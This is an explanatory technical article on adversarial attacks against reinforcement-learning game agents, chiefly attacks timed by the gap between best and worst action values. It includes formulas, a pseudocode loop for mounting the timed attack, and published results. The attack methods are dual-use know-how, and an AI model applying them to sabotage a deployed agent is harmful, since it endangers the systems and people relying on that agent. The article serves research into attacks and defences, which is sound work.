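# Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents timed by the gap between best and worst actions, and random action choice as a defence

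## How does a reinforcement-learning agent choose actions, and where can an attacker interfere?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, race simulated cars and control robots, and since 2017 they have also studied how an attacker could make a trained agent fail. In one family of attacks, the attacker interferes only when the best available action is worth far more than the worst, because many of the agent's other choices have little effect on the outcome. One proposed defence is for the agent to choose its actions partly at random. Both the attack and the defence depend on how the agent turns its observations into actions.

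### States, actions and values

Pong, a game for the Atari 2600 console, makes a convenient example. Two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it from the screen alone. The state of the game is everything inside the emulator, including where the ball is and how fast it is moving. The agent never receives the state. It receives an observation, the screen image, and a single still image does not show which way the ball is travelling. For this reason Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four images at once, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. (Many papers call this stack of images the state, and the formulas below likewise write s for whatever the agent takes as input.)

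The video runs at 60 frames a second. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 choices a second. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, checked each one by hand and found only three different effects: do nothing, move up and move down.

A policy is the rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions, written π(a | s). After each action the agent receives a reward, which in Pong is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and otherwise 0. The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

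Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point the agent will win 60 choices (four seconds) from now counts for 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55.

The state value V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. While the ball is on the far side of the screen, the Q-values of the three moves are nearly equal, because the agent has time to correct any of them. As the ball reaches the paddle, one move saves the point and another loses it, so their Q-values move further apart.

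The agent of Mnih and colleagues was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the four images and outputs an estimate of each action's Q-value in a single pass. Its training is based on the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action should equal the reward that follows plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. The agent plays, stores what happened, draws stored moments at random and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. A DQN has no separate policy, so the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. In Pong, it beat the built-in opponent by 20 points on average, while random play lost by 20.4 and an expert human lost by 3.

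An actor-critic agent learns its action probabilities directly. The best-known early example is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) trained it by running many copies of the agent in parallel. Its network has shared layers and two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The critic gives a single number, an estimate of V(s). Training compares the return that followed an action with the critic's estimate. The difference approximates the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and the update makes the action more likely if the return was above the estimate and less likely if it was below. Another term in the training objective favours spread-out probabilities, which keeps the agent from settling too early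 on one action. An A3C network doesn't output a Q-value for each action, so anyone comparing the best action with the worst must use the probabilities instead.

### Greedy and random selection

The same Q-values can lead to different behaviour, depending on the selection rule. Greedy selection always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Under ε-greedy selection the agent does this with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all K actions, so the best action has a total probability of 1 − ε + ε/K. Softmax selection grades the probabilities by value:

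π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T), where the sum runs over all actions b.

T is the temperature. As T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy, and as T grows the choice approaches a uniform draw. Suppose a Pong agent's estimates are 0.5 for up, 0 for doing nothing and −0.5 for down. The rules then give these probabilities:

| Selection rule | Up | Nothing | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
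| ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 0.967 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Softmax, T = 10 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 |

When an ε-greedy agent chooses at random, it is as likely to take the worst action as the second best. Softmax selection mostly avoids the worst action, provided the temperature T is low compared with the differences between Q-values. Multiplying every Q-value by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten, so T is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

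These rules apply both during and after training. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their DQN with ε = 0.05, while other researchers have run DQN agents greedily.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker can completely change the output of a neural network that reads images by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the way small changes add up. Suppose a linear function multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the changes push the output in the same direction. An Atari agent's input consists of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, moving each by 0.001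 shifts a linear output as much as moving one pixel with a weight of average size by about 28, although a real pixel can move by at most 1. Deep networks are not linear, but they are close enough to linear over small changes for the attack to work.

The limit ε (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy selection) is the most that any single pixel can change. This is a limit in the maximum norm, or L∞. An attacker might instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2) or the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (L1). Either of these allows larger changes to a few pixels.

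Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker adds to the image x the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The loss J measures how far the network's output is from the label y, and the gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase J. The attacker needs to compute this gradient only once. Attackers aren't given the correct action in a game, so they usually use the agent's own preferred action as y. Increasing the loss then pushes the network away from that action and towards another.

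Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α and, after each step, moves the image back to the nearest point within the limit, an operation written Π:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y))].

PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient at each step, so it works better on nonlinear networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

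Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the problem the other way round. Their method looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network choose a class t which the attacker has named in advance. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero or less exactly when t wins, and the constant c balances a small change against a successful one. FGSM can also aim at a named class, but it aims badly. With randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner found that it succeeded on 42% of images of handwritten digits and on 2% of images from the thousand-class ImageNet collection, while their own attack succeeded on all of them. The price was speed: their attack typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it never needed more than a few minutes per image.

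Being able to target a specific action helps an attacker considerably against a game-playing agent. Pong's six actions include duplicates, so an attack that only displaces the agent's preferred action may replace one "up" with another and change nothing. An attack that targets "down" avoids this problem.

### Points of attack

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, and an attacker can interfere at several points in this loop. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they tamper with the state, the action, the reward or the model. Attacks on the agent's observations and actions matter most here. In an observation attack, the attacker alters the images the agent receives without changing the game itself. In an action override, the agent sees the true screen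 and chooses "up", but the attacker sends "down" to the game instead.

According to *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), overriding the agent's action and altering its observation are essentially equivalent, since each replaces the agent's policy with a different one. In practice, an override gives the attacker more power because it can force any action. An observation attack works only if some altered image within the size limit makes the network choose badly. When the agent draws its action at random, even a good adversarial image only changes the probability of each action.

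Attacks also differ in whether they happen during training or at test time. During training, an attacker can corrupt the agent's experience so that it learns a faulty policy. At test time, the attacker interferes with a trained agent whose weights no longer change. Attacks timed to decisive moments usually happen at test time, because they rely on an agent that has already learned to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

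Attackers also differ in what they know about the agent. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) reserves "black-box" for an attacker who can only query the system and see its outputs, and uses "gray-box" for one who knows the training method and builds a substitute network. Other researchers call both "black-box".

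### The attack at every step

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were among the first to apply adversarial examples to trained agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, A3C and TRPO, another method that learns action probabilities directly. For each game and method, they trained five networks and kept at most three of the best. They then added an FGSM perturbation to every observation and averaged the scores over ten episodes.

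A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes which Q-value is highest, so the gradient of a greedy choice is zero nearly everywhere and is little use for computing a perturbation. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the DQN's Q-values through a softmax with T = 1 when they computed the perturbation, while the agent still chose its actions greedily.

In many cases a limit of ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That is less than one brightness step of an 8-bit image (1/255, about 0.004), so an ordinary screen couldn't display the perturbation, and the attacker has to add it to the numbers that enter the network. With the same ε, perturbations under an L1 limit did the most damage, and in one Pong example the best of them added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations built on a separately trained network did less harm, especially when the two networks were trained by different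 methods, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games.

The DQN agents, the only greedy ones, were more fragile than the others. The comparison cannot show whether the others' random choice of action protected them, because the agents also differed in how they had learned, and some combinations of game and method had only one network.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called this approach the uniform attack and argued that perturbing every observation makes the attacker more likely to be caught. They did not test this claim against a detector. The attack does require many interventions. Kos and Song made about 125 injections per episode when they perturbed every tenth frame of Pong, which implies about 1,250 for an attack on every frame.

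Some attacks can be computed fast enough to use on a running agent. A new frame arrives every 17 milliseconds, and Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, put earlier fast attacks at about 1.8 milliseconds. They judged attacks that solve an optimisation problem for each observation too slow for live use. The attacker also does not need a new perturbation for every frame. Kos and Song recomputed theirs on every tenth frame, reused it in between, and did as much damage as with a new one each time. The attack was far weaker when they left the frames in between clean.

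Tekgul and Marchal prepared a single universal perturbation in advance, which took 0.027 milliseconds to apply and matched earlier attacks in three Atari games. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), such perturbations take very little computation but are generally less effective than tailored ones. Tekgul and Marchal also pointed out a difficulty that even a fast attack faces. The agent's input includes earlier images, so an attack computed over the whole stack has to change images that the agent may already have stored in its memory.

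Lin and colleagues also objected to wasted perturbations. While the ball is far from the paddle, a wrong move does the agent no harm, so a perturbation then risks revealing the attacker for no gain. Their strategically-timed attack intervenes only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another.

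## Why does the gap between the best and worst action tell an attacker when to strike?

The value gap of a state is the highest Q-value in that state minus the lowest:

G(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

For the Pong agent with estimates of 0.5 for up, 0 for doing nothing and −0.5 for down, the gap is one point. The gap is a sensible trigger for an attack because, for a greedy agent with accurate Q-values, it equals the most return an attacker can take away by forcing one action.

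### The cost of one forced action

Suppose an attacker forces action a in state s and then leaves the agent alone. The agent can then expect a return of Q(s, a), where without the attack it could have expected V(s). The expected loss is therefore

V(s) − Q(s, a),

and the attacker maximises it by forcing the action with the lowest Q-value. A greedy agent with correct Q-values always takes the best action, so its V(s) is the highest Q-value in the state and the loss is exactly the value gap.

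Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) note in *Increasing the Action Gap* that the Q-values from which an agent chooses greedily are correct for the resulting policy only if they are optimal. A trained DQN's Q-values fall short of that. Where the DQN picks an action that is not really the best, the attacker can take away less than the true value gap, because the agent is already losing part of it.

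An agent that chooses actions at random loses part of the gap even without an attack. Its V(s) is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action. If the three Pong figures are the Q-values of an agent that uses softmax selection with T = 1, then V(s) is 0.506 × 0.5 − 0.186 × 0.5, or 0.16. Forcing "down" therefore reduces the agent's expected return by 0.66 instead of 1. The agent loses the other 0.34 on average at this step through its own random choices. With ε-greedy selection at ε = 0.05, the attacker can cause a loss of 0.975, and the agent loses the other 0.025 by itself.

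An attacker who alters observations may only be able to shift the probabilities, from π(a | s) to some other π′(a | s). The expected loss is then

Σₐ [π(a | s) − π′(a | s)] Q(s, a).

If an altered image swaps the softmax agent's probabilities for up and down, the loss is 0.32, about half the loss from overriding its action.

In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) used the same calculation to attack continuous actions. At each step, their attacker looks for the small change to the action that most reduces the total reward, assuming that the agent will act normally from the next step on. They call this attack myopic because it ignores the attacker's own interference at the next step.

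### Several interventions

Q-values take no account of later attacks, but the single-step losses still add up correctly. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved in order to study how a learner can improve its policy. Let V and Q belong to the agent's normal policy, and let s₀, s₁, … and a₀, a₁, … be the states and actions of an episode under attack. Then

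expected total loss = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

The proof is short. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), so on average each term of the sum equals

γᵗV(sₜ) − γᵗrₜ − γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁).

The last part of each term cancels against the first part of the next, leaving V(s₀) minus the discounted rewards that the agent collected under attack. This difference is the total loss. Kakade and Langford write the sum as a weighted average over the visited states and actions, so their formula has a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights γᵗ. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the lemma in the same form and also gives a version for undiscounted episodes of fixed length.

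Steps without an attack add no loss on average. A greedy agent takes the action whose Q-value is V(s), so its loss is zero. If the agent acts at random, its loss at such a step can be positive or negative but averages to zero. The expected total loss is therefore the sum of the expected losses at the attacked steps. If the agent is greedy with correct Q-values and the attacker always forces the worst action, this total is the discounted sum of the value gaps at those steps. Ten attacks at steps with a gap of 0.02 reduce the agent's return by at most 0.2 points in total, while a single attack at a step with a gap of 1 reduces it by a whole point before discounting.

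A small example from Bellemare and colleagues can serve as a check. An agent repeatedly chooses between eating cake and abstaining. Cake gives a reward of 1, but half the time it moves the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining gives nothing and changes nothing. The value of the bad state is set so that eating cake once, and abstaining ever after, is worth slightly less than never eating it, say by 0.1. An attacker who forces the agent to eat once thus costs it 0.1. Now suppose the attacker forces it at every opportunity. The chance that the agent is still in the good state halves with each step, so the lemma gives

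0.1 × (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = 0.1 / (1 − γ/2),

which is about 0.198 for γ = 0.99. Bellemare and colleagues reach the same formula by working out the value of always eating cake directly.

The sum runs over the states that the agent visits under attack. The first intervention may change every state after it, so an attacker cannot record a normal episode, mark the largest gaps and expect to find them again. Choosing the best steps in advance also requires a large search, because an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack. Lin and colleagues formulated this as an optimisation problem with a cap on the number of perturbed steps, judged it too difficult to solve, and instead compared the gap in each state with a threshold as the agent reached it. This method ignores harm that builds up over several steps with small gaps.

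### The value gap and the action gap

The action gap is the highest Q-value minus the second highest. It measures how easily an error can change the agent's choice, whereas the value gap measures how much value the agent would lose by choosing the worst action instead of the best. The two are easy to confuse because they are the same when an agent has only two actions. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) analysed this two-action case. Lin and colleagues describe their measure, which compares the best action with the worst, as similar to Farahmand's.

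Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their Q-values are still far off. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than e. The greedy choice can then be wrong only in states where the gap is at most 2e, and a wrong choice there loses at most 2e in value. If states with such small gaps are also rare, the average loss shrinks faster than the error. In a test problem with a chain of 500 states, the error in the Q-values fell in proportion to γᵏ over k rounds of computation, while the loss in performance fell roughly as γ to the power 1.85k.

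The same reasoning applies when an attacker causes the errors. To make a greedy agent switch to its second-best action, an altered image must move at least one Q-value estimate by at least half the action gap. To make it choose the worst action, the image must move at least one estimate by at least half the value gap. For an observation attack, then, the most damaging moments also require the largest change in the network's output. This protects the agent less when the output responds sharply to small changes in the pixels, as it often did for the Atari agents that Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked in 2017. An attacker who overrides actions doesn't need to change the network's output.

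Training methods can also change the gap without changing how much return a bad action loses. Bellemare and colleagues designed update rules that lower the Q-values of inferior actions and leave the best action's Q-value unchanged, so that small errors are less likely to mislead the agent. In the cake example, their rule lowers the Q-value of eating from −0.1 to about −0.198, although a single forced bite still reduces the return by 0.1. An attacker who reads the gap from such an agent's network will overestimate the damage.

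### The preference score

An attacker with access to a DQN's Q-values could compare the value gap with a threshold directly. An A3C network has no such Q-values, so Lin and colleagues used a score based on probabilities:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s).

The attacker intervenes when c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax formula, even if the agent itself chooses greedily. Dividing the top and bottom of that formula by its largest term gives

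c(s) = (1 − exp(−G(s)/T)) / Σₐ exp(−(max Q − Q(s, a))/T),

where max Q is the highest Q-value in the state. The numerator depends only on the value gap and the temperature. The denominator adds 1 for the best action, almost 1 for every action that is nearly as good, and almost nothing for actions that are far worse. Four sets of Q-values show the effect:

| Q-values | Value gap | Action gap | c(s), T = 10 | c(s), T = 1 | c(s), T = 0.1 |
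|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.067 |
| 0.90, 0.20, −0.80 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.49 | 0.999 |
| 0.90, 0.89, −0.80 | 1.70 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.38 | 0.525 |
| 0.90, −0.79, −0.80 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 0.058 | 0.60 | 1.000 |

At T = 1, the first state scores 0.007 and the second 0.49, so almost any threshold separates them. At T = 0.1, the second state scores 0.999, so close to the maximum that a state with twice the value gap would score practically the same. An attacker limited to a few interventions could not tell which of those two states to attack.

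The last three states have the same value gap, yet at T = 0.1 their scores range from 0.525 to 1.000. The third scores low because two of its actions are almost equally good and split the probability. The same can happen in Pong, where some of the six actions have the same effect. If two actions share the highest Q-value, the score cannot exceed one half, however bad the worst action is, so a threshold of 0.6 would never trigger an attack. With only two actions, as in the pole-balancing task CartPole, the score is tanh(G/2T), which always rises with the gap.

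The right threshold also depends on the reward scale. If a game awarded ten times as many points for everything, every Q-value would be ten times larger, and the second state's score at T = 1 would jump from 0.49 to 0.999. With β = 0.9, the attacker would ignore that state in the first version and attack it in the second, although the agent faces the same decision in both. At a high temperature, the score saturates less and is close to G/(KT) for K actions, so it ranks states much as the value gap does, but β still has to be set separately for each game.

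No formula links an A3C agent's action probabilities to Q-values. Lin and colleagues reasoned that a well-trained agent spreads its probabilities evenly when all actions are equally good and concentrates them when one action is essential. Lee and colleagues made a similar assumption for their own attack, calling the probabilities a "noisy proxy" for reward. Whether the assumption holds depends on the training. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) note that an agent trained only to maximise its return may become almost deterministic everywhere, so that every state looks critical. They therefore added a reward for random behaviour, which encourages an agent to favour one action strongly only when the choice matters. Even then, they found Q-values more reliable for identifying critical states.

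An agent's preference for one action can also be weaker in critical states than elsewhere. *CARL* (2025) presents a training method that updates an agent only on its actions in critical states. It found that agents' choices were more spread out in these states, because the decisions were hard and had several plausible options. An attacker who relied on the preference score would tend to miss these states.

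Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the score can be high in harmless states and low in dangerous ones, and that it doesn't measure how much reward is at risk. They define "true criticality" as the expected drop in return if the agent takes n random actions in a row. They estimate it by replaying the game many times from the same moment, which is usually too slow to do live. They use these estimates to convert a score adapted from Lin and colleagues into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can probably take before its expected loss passes a chosen limit. For an A3C agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell among the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so the score, though imperfect, still identifies dangerous moments far better than chance.

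### Earlier and later uses of the gap

Researchers used the value gap to time advice well before anyone used it to time attacks. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent teach a beginner by telling it the right action a limited number of times. The teacher gave advice when the value gap, computed from its own Q-values, reached a threshold. An attacker does the reverse by forcing the worst action when the gap is that large. Torrey and Taylor trace the measure to a 1996 doctoral thesis by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was.

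In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for states with a large gap worked slightly better than giving it all at the start, though for some pairs of teacher and student the difference was not statistically significant. Advising only when the student was also about to make a mistake worked better still. The best threshold varied between 20 and 250 depending on the teacher and the student, so even with the unconverted value gap, no single threshold suits every agent in one game.

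Researchers also use the gap to explain agents to people. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS system selects video clips of the moments with the largest value gaps. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who watched such clips of three Pac-Man agents correctly judged which had learned more. A later version, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaces the value gap with the action gap. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises the original measure for selecting moments when Pac-Man is right next to food and the correct move is obvious. Selecting such moments is a drawback in an explanation but does not hurt an attack.

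Huang, Bhatia and colleagues used a slightly different quantity, the highest Q-value minus the average, to choose which moments to show to people supervising a simulated car. Sixty participants each saw two driving policies, one of which had trained for longer. Those who had seen the critical moments took control significantly more often from the worse policy, while those who had seen random moments or a one-minute drive did not. For a greedy agent with correct Q-values, the highest Q-value minus the average is the return lost on average by taking one uniformly random action, so it suits an attacker who can make the agent act randomly but can't choose its action. This quantity is 0.57 for the third state in the table and 1.13 for the fourth, although their value gaps are equal.

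*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small, deliberately harmful change to a robot's movement raises the chance of failure. When a simulated robot arm picked up a hammer, this measure peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues' measure missed that moment and peaked later, during contact. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this partly to the Q-values, because a measure that compares all actions needs an accurate Q-value for each one. The value gap is even more vulnerable to this problem because it depends on the Q-value of the worst action, which a well-trained agent seldom takes and so has little experience of.

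## How is an attack timed by the value gap mounted, and how much damage did it do?

An attacker limited to a few interventions must decide at every time step whether to interfere and, if so, which false image to show the agent. Lin and colleagues first framed both decisions as a single optimisation problem, then replaced it with a simple rule for each decision.

### The attacker's problem

Let an episode have L time steps with observations s₁, …, s_L. At each step the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ and a switch bₜ, which is 1 if the attacker applies the perturbation and 0 otherwise. The agent then sees

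s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜ δₜ,

and the attacker's task is to

minimise R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L) over all bₜ and δₜ, subject to bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ.

R₁ is the agent's expected return from the first step onwards. Γ caps the number of interventions and should be far smaller than L. If Γ equals L, the attacker can interfere at every step, as in the uniform attack.

The switches can only be on or off, while the perturbations vary continuously, so this is a mixed integer programme, a type of problem that is hard to solve in general. An attacker can place ten interventions in an episode of 1,000 steps in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, and each placement needs its own ten perturbations of 28,224 numbers. Because each perturbation can change every later observation, the attacker can evaluate a plan only by playing it out in the game or in a model of it.

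Lin and colleagues therefore considered one step at a time. Their first rule determines when to attack by setting bₜ from the agent's preferences in the current state, and their second determines how to attack by computing δₜ for the steps the first selects. An attacker following these rules will not, for example, nudge a Pong paddle away from the ball over several frames until the agent can no longer get back in time.

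### The attack, step by step

The timing rule compares the preference score c(s) with the threshold β. For DQN agents, the attacker must first convert Q-values into probabilities using a softmax, and Lin and colleagues set its temperature T to 1.

Two moments from a game of Pong illustrate the rule. At step 84 the score was above the threshold, and a small perturbation changed the agent's move from up to down, so the agent missed the ball. At step 25 the score was below the threshold, and a perturbation had no effect on the reward.

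Lin and colleagues computed the perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's method, which they chose over FGSM because it also defeats several defences developed against earlier attacks. The target was the agent's least preferred action. The attacker can identify this action without knowing the game, because a well-trained agent's own output indicates which action is worst. The optimiser stopped once the largest change to any pixel fell below 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is a little under two brightness steps of an 8-bit image, and seven times the limit at which Huang and colleagues had already halved many agents' scores.

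The whole attack fits in a short loop:

```
choose a threshold β
for each time step of the episode:
    s ← the true observation
    p ← the agent's action probabilities at s
        (for a DQN: softmax of its Q-values, with T = 1)
    c ← max(p) − min(p)
    if c ≥ β:
        w ← the action with the lowest probability in p
        δ ← a perturbation that makes w the preferred action,
            changing no pixel by more than 0.007
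        show the agent s + δ
    else:
        show the agent s
    the agent acts and the game moves on
```

The loop does not include the cap Γ on interventions. Raising β reduces their number, but an episode with many high-scoring states can still exceed the cap, so the attacker must find a suitable β by trial and error. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises timed attacks for depending on a threshold that the attacker sets by hand. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), which tested a related attack, inferred that the same threshold selects far fewer frames for a DQN than for a network that outputs probabilities directly.

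A more recent attack, described in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fixes the attack rate instead. It ranks states by a measure of importance and intervenes only in the top share ξ. It also pauses whenever its interventions so far reach ξ times the number of steps played. With ξ = 0.25, the attacker can have intervened at most 100 times by step 400.

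### Results in five Atari games

Lin and colleagues trained agents with DQN and with A3C on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They chose the games to cover a range of agent skill, from Ms. Pac-Man, which trained agents play worse than people do, to Pong, which they play better. For each game and training method, they ran the attack with several values of β and plotted the total reward against the attack rate that each value produced. At β = 0 the attacker intervenes at every step, because c(s) is never negative.

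They then looked for the lowest attack rate at which the timed attack reduced the agent's reward as much as the uniform attack did. On average, the timed attack needed to intervene at 25% of the time steps, a quarter as often as the uniform attack.

The DQN agents were more fragile than the A3C agents in most or all of the games except Pong. Because A3C generally outperforms DQN on Atari games, Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since the two kinds of agent differ in many other ways. The attacker also timed the attacks differently, using the network's own probabilities for A3C and converted Q-values for DQN, so one agent may have faced better-timed attacks than the other at the same attack rate. Huang and colleagues, who attacked at every step and so had no timing rule, also found DQN agents more fragile, but Pong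 was one of their clearest cases.

The same paper also describes the enchanting attack, which tries to lead the agent to a state the attacker chooses. A video-prediction model forecasts where different sequences of actions would lead, and a planner picks the best sequence. The attacker then uses a perturbation to make the agent take the first action in that sequence, and plans again. In attacks of fewer than 40 steps, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

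### What the curves leave open

The 25% figure does not show how much of the saving came from good timing, because Lin and colleagues report no comparison with an attack on the same number of randomly chosen steps. The uniform attack may perturb more steps than it needs to. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the agent's score cannot fall below −21, and once the agent is losing every point, further perturbations can't lower its score. An attacker who skipped steps at random might therefore have done the same damage with fewer perturbations than the uniform attack, though probably not with as few as the timed attack.

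*When Actions Disappear* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind in Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. The attacker makes the agent's best action unavailable in a fixed number of situations. One attacker ranked the situations by how often the agent reached them and how much value was at stake there, according to the agent's Q-values. With three situations to attack, it reduced the agent's average reward to −0.29 (± 0.09), while choosing situations at random reduced it to −0.19 (± 0.06). The result favours choosing by value, but the two ranges overlap, and removing an action in a card game is very different from altering pixels in an Atari game.

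The attack rate is also an awkward measure, because an attack can change the length of the episode. In the six games studied in *Minimalistic Attacks*, episodes became shorter as the attacker altered more frames. Two attacks with the same rate can therefore involve very different numbers of interventions. A 10% rate means 100 interventions in a 1,000-step episode but 40 in one that ends after 400 steps.

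The 25% figure is an average over five games, and a smaller share of steps can be enough. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reran the attack on A3C agents in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* and needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. The timing rule is also a shortcut, so better attacks may exist. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a small decision problem in which an attacker who uses such a rule misses the worst outcome available.

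Attacks with fewer interventions are not necessarily harder to detect. Making an agent abandon a strong preference once might be more conspicuous than changing several choices about which it is indifferent. According to *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some attackers who care most about stealth use the opposite rule and intervene only when the Q-values vary little.

### Timing by the value of the state

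Kos and Song came closer to a fair test of timing, although they used the critic's estimate of the state's value, V(s), as the trigger instead of the value gap. They attacked when this estimate, computed from the unaltered frame, was above a threshold. They reasoned that the attacker should disrupt the agent when it is about to earn a reward.

The test used an A3C agent playing Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels, with FGSM perturbations limited to 0.001. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the same agent, so perturbations this small did harm only because of their direction. With the value threshold at 1.4, the attacker made about 120 injections per episode. Perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 injections and did far less damage. Since both attacks used the same kind of perturbation about equally often, the difference must come from which frames the attacker chose.

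That doesn't necessarily mean the high-value moments made the difference. An attacker who perturbs every tenth frame leaves the agent nine clean frames in which to correct each mistake. The critic's estimate tends to change gradually as the ball moves, so the frames above the threshold probably came in unbroken runs. Several perturbed frames in a row might do more harm than the same number spread out, even at an ordinary moment. To separate the two explanations, Kos and Song would have had to attack in equally long runs at random times. They also tested only one game and one training method.

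There is a further reason to doubt the value of a state as a trigger: it indicates how well the agent is doing, whereas the value gap indicates how much depends on its next action. Suppose a greedy agent has the following Q-values at four moments in a game of Pong, counting only the current point:

| Moment | Up | Nothing | Down | V(s) | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball approaching, still far away | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
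| Ball about to reach the agent's paddle | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ball already past the opponent's paddle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast ball that the agent can only just reach | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

An attacker who intervenes when V(s) exceeds 0.8 attacks only at the third moment, when the agent has already won the point and no action can change that. Attacking when the value gap is at least 0.8 instead targets the second and fourth moments, where one wrong move loses the agent most of a point or more. No threshold on V(s) can separate the first two moments, because V(s) is the same at both.

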